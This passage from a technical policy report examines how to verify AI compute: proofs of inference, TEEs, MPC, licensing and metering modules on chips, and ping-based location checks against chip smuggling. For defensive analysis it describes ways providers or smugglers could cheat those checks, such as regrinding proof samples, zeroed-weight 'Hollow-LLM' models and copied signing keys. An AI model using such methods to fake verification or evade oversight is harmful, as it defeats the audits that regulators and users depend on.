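Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving one 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion weights. A training run processes far more than 512 tokens, so proving all of it this way would be impractical.

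Companies are also trying to sell proofs. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that its early results come from a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and integer arithmetic for matrix multiplication.

### What confidential computing and MPC cost

Running a model in a TEE takes little extra computing. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which confidential computing reduced throughput by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU probably adds a fixed overhead that is spread across simultaneous requests. By these measurements, a proof that takes 90 times as long as inference adds roughly 500 to 3,000 times as much computing as the TEE does.

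These measurements don't include other costs of using TEEs, such as reproducible builds, firmware updates and guards for the data centre. They also don't cover a model spread over many GPUs, where encrypting the traffic between GPUs could slow the model down further.

MPC needs a lot of communication. Suppose a user wants to hide the number 7 from two computers that calculate modulo 100. The user sends 61 to one and 46 to the other, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Either number alone looks random. To multiply the secret by a public number, say 3, each computer multiplies its number separately. They get 83 and 38, which add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100. If the multiplier is a secret weight, however, the computers have to exchange messages. Nonlinear functions need several exchanges.

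A language model repeats this in every layer. If each of 32 layers needed 100 exchanges and each exchange took a millisecond, the exchanges alone would take 3.2 seconds per token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) says that MPC and homomorphic encryption both add significant overhead, and that much of MPC's comes from communication. PUMA, an MPC system that Dong and colleagues published in 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

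MPC could in principle hide both the weights and the test questions during an audit, without requiring trust in any hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can't do this alone, because the developer needs to see the questions to run the model. At PUMA's speed, however, MPC would take more than 14 months to generate 500 replies of 256 tokens one after another. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* would take about 19 hours to do the same in a TEE without a GPU. Newer MPC systems may be faster, but they would have to be more than 500 times faster than PUMA to match that.

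Gloria Z thinks researchers generally agree that TEEs are more practical than homomorphic encryption for private AI services. This judgement is based on today's computing overhead, and a user who fears a physical attack might still prefer homomorphic encryption, though slower, for a few very sensitive prompts.

### Proving a random sample

A provider can reduce the overhead by proving only some of its answers. If a proof takes k times the resources of the inference and the provider proves a share p of its answers, the total is about 1 + pk times the resources needed for inference alone. If m of the answers are false and the sample is random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The table uses k = 50, from Sable, and k = 93, the upper figure for FlashProve.

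| Share proved | Total cost, k = 50 | Total cost, k = 93 | Chance of catching 10 false answers | Chance of catching 100 | Chance of catching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.93 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 6 | 10.3 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, because the swap saves money only if it affects many requests. It works badly against rare misconduct: at p = 1%, a provider that removed the safeguards for one customer's ten requests would escape detection about nine times out of ten, even if each proof covered the safeguards as well as the model.

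Song reaches a similar figure for p, the share of replies proved. Proving a reply from a model with 600 million weights took about 103 times as long as generating it, so an operator would have to prove about 1% of replies or fewer to spend less time on proofs than on serving users.

The provider can also prove only part of each answer. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 segments. Their system always proves the first and last, and picks three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 is false, a check has a 1.9% chance of catching it, and 160 independent checks would be needed for a 95% chance. If the provider also proved only 1% of its requests, it would take about 16,000 such false answers to reach the same 95%.

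The provider must commit to its work before it knows the sample of segments it will have to prove. If it derives the sample by hashing its own results, it can falsify part of an answer, check the sample, and try again until the sample misses the false segments. Lim and Yong found that one attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2. At that speed, a provider with a one in 100 chance of escaping each sample would need just over a second of attempts on average. To prevent this, they propose that a separate service record the provider's commitment before anyone draws the sample. The scheme also needs a rule for missing proofs. Otherwise, a provider could blame a technical fault whenever the sample would expose it.

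*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that checks only a few random paths through the network, from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12.4 milliseconds. One check gives weaker evidence than a full proof, so the method relies on repeated checks. Each proof also has to contain the weights along its path, so the method is a poor choice for a model whose weights must stay secret.

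Recomputation usually takes less compute than proving because k is about 1. According to Song, one recomputation method, DiFR, can detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. But the checker needs the random seed, and the developer has to trust the checker with the weights.

### What proofs still take on trust

A proof identifies the weights by their commitment, so the user has to get that commitment from someone other than the provider, or check it. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open model, but for a secret model the user needs an auditor to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model the auditor tested. Solberg adds that the user must see the whole input. If the provider puts a hidden system prompt before the user's text, the proof covers a different request from the one the user sent.

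The proof system that Lim and Yong used also needs public parameters, and whoever generates them may learn a secret that lets them forge proofs. That secret is about as dangerous as a chip vendor's signing key, so a real deployment would need a carefully supervised procedure to create the parameters. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions and have no such secret.

All of them rely on cryptographic assumptions, and newer ones can fail suddenly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke SIKE, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant encryption. At SIKE's lowest security level, their attack recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core, although experts had been examining the scheme for more than four years. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure. Sable and FlashProve don't use SIKE, but the case shows that years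 of expert review can miss a serious weakness. Attestation faces the same risk because it relies on the signature scheme behind the vendor's certificates.

Software that implements a protocol could have bugs even if the mathematics is right. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Solberg points out that they tested the implementation but did not prove it correct. Sable's protocol has no machine-checked proof yet.

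A valid proof can also mislead people about how much computation a model does. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but sets many of its weights to zero, or arranges them so that most of the computation is trivial. The proof is still valid because the answer did come from those weights.

Like attestation, a proof about one computation does not rule out other computations. A provider could supply a proof with every answer it gives to the public while running the same model without safeguards for someone else.

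### Combining the methods

The table compares the methods on a single request. The TEE's largest model is the on-premises version of Google's Gemini.

| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | Computing cost | Largest model shown | What stays hidden | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | Chip vendors and whoever has physical access | 2.9% to 15.4% lower throughput on an H100 | Gemini, size undisclosed | Weights and prompts, from the operator | Stolen keys, firmware flaws, side channels, devices on the memory |
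| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Whoever vouches for the commitment | 71 to 93 times prompt processing | 400.7 billion weights | Weights, from the verifier | Flaws in the cryptography or software |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | Nobody else, if the weights are public | 41 to 50 times inference, or about 90 times with a faster program | 32.5 billion weights | Nothing reliably | Flaws in the cryptography or software |
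| MPC (PUMA) | The computers' owners not to collude | About 5 minutes per token | 7 billion weights | Weights and prompts | Collusion |
| Recomputation | The checker to protect the weights | About 1 times inference | Any model the checker can run | Nothing from the checker | A predictable sample, or a leak by the checker |

TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for using both. The survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) describes a hybrid in which a TEE attests to every answer, outsiders can challenge suspicious ones, and the provider must produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random few. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, organised by FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the funder Longview Philanthropy, covered confidential computing, proofs and recomputation together. Anthropic suggests proofs of inference could become one of several tools for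 checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

On the figures above, a TEE that adds 3% and proofs for 0.1% of answers at k = 50 would together add about 8% to the cost of ordinary inference. If a provider extracted an attestation key and forged quotes to pass off a cheaper model as the real one, the proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it after about 3,000 answers from the cheaper model. The TEE would give users privacy and cover parts of the service that take a lot of computation to prove. A proof could also cover the safety classifier, which is usually a much smaller neural network than the main model.

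A system that combines a TEE with zero-knowledge proofs would have to keep prompts secret from the provider, but the prover needs to read them. Running the prover inside the TEE would solve this. Someone who broke the hardware could read the prompts, but they still couldn't prove a false answer.

Recomputation could also use a TEE. The developer would release the weights only to an attested machine that reruns a random sample of requests and reports whether the answers match the originals, so the party doing the checking would never hold the weights. Gloria Z notes that several proposals already use confidential virtual machines for recomputation. This would take far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but a provider that could forge attestations for its main service might also be able to forge them for the checking machine, unless it had no access to that machine's hardware.

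Rounding is also a problem for hybrids that use exact proofs. If the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and proves answers from the integer one, honest answers will often fail to match, since Solberg's measurements suggest that about one token in seven would differ. The provider could serve the integer version to everyone and accept the loss of accuracy, or use a proof that tolerates rounding errors but leaves some room for cheating.

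## Designs for one security module on the AI chip

Chip companies designed today's TEEs for customers who want protection, and an operator who doesn't want it can usually leave it off. Several research groups have proposed giving every AI chip a security module that could also disable the chip. The same module could protect model weights, enforce export controls and limit how much computing a company does without permission. The proposals are design studies and rely more on engineering arguments than on tests.

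### What the module would do

Two American reports set out the idea in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a hardened module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and it had a valid operating licence, where the rules required one. A RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examines licences, usage meters and limits on the connections between chips.

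CNAS points out that companies already use many of the necessary parts. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a TPM to prevent cheating. The table shows what each function would contribute.

| Function | Protecting weights | Export control | Limiting usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity (a number and secret key unique to the chip) | Lets a key server recognise approved chips | Ties a licence to one chip | Links usage to one chip |
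| Secure boot (only firmware signed by the manufacturer runs) | Keeps out firmware that copies weights | Keeps out firmware without the licence check | Keeps out firmware that misreports usage |
| Rollback protection (older firmware can't run) | Keeps out versions with known flaws | Keeps out versions from before licensing | Keeps out versions from before metering |
| Attestation | Lets a key server check the machine | Shows that the owner installed the licensing firmware | Produces signed usage reports |
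| Link encryption | Hides weights from anyone tapping the cables | Can keep exported chips in small groups | Can cap the number of chips in a training run |
| Tamper protection | Deletes keys before a thief can read them | Stops owners from removing the licence check | Protects the meter |
| Usage meter | None | Shows when a licence has run out | Counts the computing done |
| Licence check | Can force owners to install security updates | Disables smuggled chips | Stops work beyond the allowance |

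Most of these functions would help a company that only wanted to protect its model weights. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues recommends device identity, secure key storage, attestation, encrypted links and tamper protection for AI chips on security grounds alone.

The meter and the licence check are different because they restrict the chip's owner. They could help expose unfiltered models on machines that the operator never attests. If every chip needed a licence, a regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had received evidence of what the chip had been doing, as Petrie and Aarne suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Neither mechanism would cover chips without the module.

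### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple licensing system for existing chips. A licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the operator can request the file by email and load it by hand. A licence for 10^15 cycles would work like this:

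1. The operator of chip 4711 applies to the regulator, which signs licence 17 for that chip.
2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for chip 4711 and that 17 is higher than the number of any licence it has used before.
3. The chip records the number 17 in memory that the operator can't rewrite, and adds 10^15 to its counter.
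4. The counter falls by one with every clock cycle. At 2 billion cycles a second, it reaches zero after 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.
5. If the operator has loaded licence 18 by then, the chip repeats the checks and continues. Otherwise it stops.

The signature prevents forgery, the identity number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents reuse. Secure boot and rollback protection stop the owner from replacing the firmware that makes these checks.

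Petrie's chip stops completely when its licence runs out. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues also consider throttling in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers. An unlicensed chip could run slowly or lose only one ability, such as fast transfers to memory. They note that Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors.

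At an H100's peak rate of about 2 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second, the example licence allows up to 10^21 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked, would need at least 100,000 such licences. A regulator would be very unlikely to miss an order of that size, but a count of clock cycles doesn't show whether a chip is training a new model or answering users' questions. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list more informative measures, including matrix multiplications, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy. Tampering with one meter would be less likely to work on a chip that compared several of these measures.

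A chip's memory limits how many used licences it can record. The most secure place to record them is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months in the example. For them to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. The chip also loses the unused part of a licence whenever it loses power, so frequent power cuts would use up the fuses sooner.

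Longer licences also slow the response to an emergency, because a regulator can't cancel a licence that an offline chip has already accepted. An owner could stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests issuing new ones only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones.

### Counting the operations in a whole training run

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design that could show how much computing went into a model trained on thousands of chips, which a meter on one chip can't do. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, open-source "guarantee processor" that monitors it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and is the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled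 Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies it to relations between states.

An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The 2025 reports relax the first requirement for some uses, where tampering would only need to leave visible evidence.

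Petrie and Aarne would place the guarantee processor where data enters and leaves the chip, to count operations across a cluster. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its 2,000 again to get 5,000. The guarantee processors therefore attach a log with a separate entry for each chip, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange in training.

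A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect large amounts of incoming data, or that the system delay the data's use. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations in total. The delay could also hold up legitimate work, such as further training of a finished model.

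Even a perfect meter can't show how people use the results of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for software flaws, where the chip performs similar computations whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail, but the prototype is much simpler than the full design. In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined owner because they were made for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

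### Limiting the connections between chips

Training the largest models requires fast connections between many chips, so a regulator could limit those connections instead of counting operations. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", chips exchange data quickly within a predetermined group and only slowly outside it. This is awkward in practice because chips fail and someone has to authorise the replacements. With an "adjustable cap", each chip verifies the identity of the chips it connects to, and the regulator can change the maximum number of chips it may connect to.

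Encrypting the links between chips protects weights in transit. It could also limit how the chips are used, because whoever controls the decryption keys controls which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. Customers already want this kind of protection, so chip companies have a commercial reason to add it.

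An owner who wants to run many smuggled chips without licences has to defeat the module on each one, but to evade connection limits the owner may need to compromise only a few chips, which can then pass combined training updates between two groups. New methods of training across distant data centres need less communication, so they would make the limits easier to evade.

### Sealing the chip

The owner has physical access to the module, and the attacks on server memory show how cheaply someone with such access can defeat hardware that wasn't built to resist it. The three uses need different kinds of enclosure:

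- If auditors only want to check past usage, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. It doesn't stop an attack, but an inspector can see that one has happened.
- If the enclosure protects weights, evidence after the theft comes too late. It has to detect the attack and delete the keys first.
- If it enforces a limit on an owner who doesn't mind being caught, it has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the limit.

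An enclosure can detect an intrusion with a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. It can also derive a secret key from those properties, so that damage to the mesh destroys the key. Designers have considered disabling the chip with a high-voltage pulse, fuses spread throughout the circuits, or a thin layer of flammable material.

Makers of small security processors have used such enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest US government rating for physical protection, all from IBM or Private Machines. An AI chip is harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to carry it through the barrier without giving an attacker a way in.

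Repairs are another difficulty. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain something that needs replacing. If 5% of chips failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 98% chance of at least one failure per year. The operator could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per chip is unknown. They therefore suggest starting with seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were reportedly breakable, but breaking thousands without anyone noticing would be much harder than breaking one.

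### How soon it could be ready

| Approach | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a licence check to existing chips through firmware | Up to 1 year | Petrie |
| Add enclosures and monitoring parts to existing machines | 2 to 4 years, if they are easy to integrate | Petrie and Aarne |
| Develop a hardened module for new chips | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| Wait for new chips with flexHEG to replace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

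The last estimate is one to four years to redesign the leading chips, plus another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced models. If manufacturers started the redesign in December 2026, the older chips would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Firmware is faster because the H100, judging by its documentation, already seems to have secure boot and rollback protection. An update could use them to add a licence check, but it couldn't add a tamper-resistant meter or enclosure. An attacker might also get past secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. And owners would have to install an update that restricts them, so Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips.

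Policy researchers looking for quick results have mostly proposed other measures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists measures that could be ready in about a year, including inspections, checks on customers and the use of existing attestation features to estimate a chip's location. The list does not include licences or meters.

### The case for sharing one module

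As with attestation, the main argument for sharing is commercial. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could first pay for hardware that protects their models, and governments could then require the same hardware for some exported chips. States that later want to limit dangerous training would find much of the equipment already in data centres.

Export rules could strengthen the commercial incentive. CNAS wants the US government to promise chip companies better access to foreign markets if they add specified security features. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposed amending the US rules of January 2025 so that a company in some countries could import only 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without an export licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. At the prices Burga uses, the higher limit would allow about $37 million a year in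 extra sales per customer. Burga wouldn't extend the offer to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the features.

Sharing a module also saves money on development and audits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project to build a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, which weight protection alone might not justify. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI. A small open-source module would be easier to inspect than a whole GPU. Inspectors would also have to check that the factory had built it correctly. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique provides enough protection during manufacturing. An audit combining several techniques would be expensive to repeat for three separate modules.

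### The case against it

A single flaw could defeat every function at once. If a bug in the module's secure boot let an owner load altered firmware, the owner could remove the licence check and the meter, and a thief could use the same bug to steal the keys to the weights and forge attestation quotes. Separate modules would limit the damage only if they didn't rely on the same start-up code.

A shared module also concentrates power. Whoever signs its firmware, or steals the signing key, could remove everyone's protection or stop every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government might use this control to restrict legitimate work or expand surveillance.

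The third problem is the owner's incentives. If a module only protects weights, a cloud company that finds a flaw in it has good reason to report the flaw. If the same flaw also lets the company avoid a limit on training, the company may prefer to keep it secret, which leaves the weights exposed to any thief who discovers the flaw. The company also has thousands of chips to experiment on. Adding usage limits could therefore make the module worse at protecting weights, even if the engineers make no mistakes.

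### Several signers and separate functions

The flexHEG reports propose dividing control of updates among several organisations. Suppose five organisations hold signing keys and any three can approve an update. A thief with two keys can't change the rules, but three organisations that refuse to sign can block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for changes to the whole system than for adjustments to a setting within agreed limits.

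Licences need their own signing rule, because a chip eventually stops working if the signers refuse to renew its licence. If each renewal needed four of the five signatures, any two organisations could shut down everyone's chips by refusing, but if it needed only two, four would have to refuse. The designers could also guarantee a minimum level of use that no update could take away, but nobody could then fix a flaw in that part of the firmware without the owners' cooperation.

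Licences can reduce the damage from flaws that owners keep secret. Each licence could require a minimum firmware version, so that once someone else found and fixed a flaw, owners would have to install the fix to keep their chips running. This doesn't help while only the owner knows about the flaw.

Some designs separate or duplicate the hardware. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response independent of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger that response remotely. Petrie and Aarne suggest three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would act only when at least two agreed.

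*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up to Petrie's firmware design, proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip that each check for permission separately. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks instead of one, but if the blocks shared a design, one logical error could still defeat them all.

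A more modest version of flexHEG would drop enforcement and only report what the chip had done. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no coercive power they don't already have. It would also remove the danger that a faulty or malicious update could stop every chip. The owner would have no technical limit to break, but would still have a reason to forge any report that would otherwise reveal a violation.

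## Trials, cost estimates and legislation on checking where chips are

The hardened modules described above would take years to reach data centres, but many AI chips already have one of their parts, a secret key that identifies the chip. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and US lawmakers want to use this key to catch smugglers. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Burga says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

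### How many chips reach China

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. A shell company in Malaysia or another permitted country imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traces restricted chips to university purchases.

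Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely because nobody can count the shipments that escaped detection. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. Customs records suggest a smaller number for the route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* considers smuggling a possible explanation for the gap. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, a gap of about $3 billion would correspond to about 60,000 chips.

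In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. They also rely partly on a gap in customs records, but acknowledge that such gaps can have innocent causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them. They suspect the gap involves AI chips mainly because the average price per server is so high.

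NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in December 2026.

### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

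maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km.

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer over fibre, so an answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume the signal travels at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from Singapore, which still excludes Hainan.

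The owner can delay an answer but can't send it early, because the chip can't sign a random number it hasn't received. A false delay only makes the chip look farther away, so the owner can't use one to pass off a chip in Shenzhen as a chip in Kuala Lumpur. Slow networks have the same effect on honest owners' chips, so the landmark can send many pings and keep the fastest answer. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

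The time a chip takes to sign also counts, because every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the limit. The 140 milliseconds that Contrast took to connect and produce a quote on AMD would add 14,000 km. A protocol can avoid this by timing a quick exchange and having the chip sign afterwards. The chip generates a secret random number in advance, answers the landmark's number with the XOR of the two, and then signs a record of both. A smuggler's computer near the landmark can't answer in time because it doesn't have the secret number.

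IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds this kind of method the most promising. GPS is more precise but easier to fake, and its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. To be that accurate, a ping can include only about 0.3 milliseconds of unexplained delay. This accuracy would often be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not for an auditor to confirm that a machine is inside a particular guarded building.

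### Copied keys, silent chips and remote customers

A fast answer shows only that the signing key is nearby. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, as researchers have done with Intel server processors, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer the landmark's pings quickly and with a valid signature while the chip runs in China.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it would need much larger tests before BIS could rely on it. For example, a method that made no mistakes on 100 chips could still have a true error rate of 3%, which would mean 3,000 mistakes among 100,000 chips.

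A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The landmark would then stop receiving responses, but this would also happen if the chip were broken or in storage. An investigator would have to find out why the chip had stopped responding, and would first need a list of the chips that should be responding. IAPS recommends combining pings with a central registry of chips.

Pings also can't show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent chips that stay in Malaysia, and those chips will pass every location check. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

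### The H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's tool

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on NVIDIA's H100. The demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a working system may not need its own network of machines. This is good evidence that existing chips can support the method, but little evidence of how well it would withstand a smuggler who had opened the server.

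NVIDIA has built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Bloomberg, the announcement departs from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

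The requirement leaves gaps. NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on attestation, which NVIDIA supports for this purpose only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 can sign attestation reports too, as the demonstration shows, but the tool wouldn't give BIS signed evidence about the many H100s already abroad. The rule applies to neoclouds, and a shell company that never intends to run a cloud service may not count as one.

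### What pings and inspections cost

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 each. The number of landmarks could explain much of the difference, since a dozen at that price would cost $900,000 over three years. Even the highest figure is small compared with the price of the chips, as it would come to $12.50 per chip a year if spread over a million chips.

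The most detailed comparison with other methods is in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Chips mailed in for inspection | No |
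| Video inspections | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| GPS | No |
| Estimates from the networks a chip connects to | No |
| Pings | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then compared the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar in every scenario. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on a single favorable assumption, although it still depends on how the model represents smugglers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much.

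CSET recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors can discover that a computer with a copied key is answering pings in place of a chip, and they can use ping results to decide which sites to visit first. Feldgoise doesn't expect any system to stop smuggling completely. The aim is to give investigators leads and break up large operations.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

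The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representative Bill Foster introduced a matching House bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on chips in two export-control categories. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

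That text set a deadline of 180 days after enactment. Some critics considered this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. But Petrie told Transformer that NVIDIA's processors already contain the key that location checks need, and IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the legislation in March 2026. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department issue standards and would allow inspections as one way to comply. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it stands to gain from the law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that by November the options for complying were facility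 inspections, pings and "company attestations", which presumably means a company's own statements rather than quotes signed by a chip.

The bill doesn't call for the licence checks that could switch off a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from the 2025 text under which nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The clause wouldn't forbid companies from adding either.

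### Objections from industry and from critics who want more

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress to review their feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

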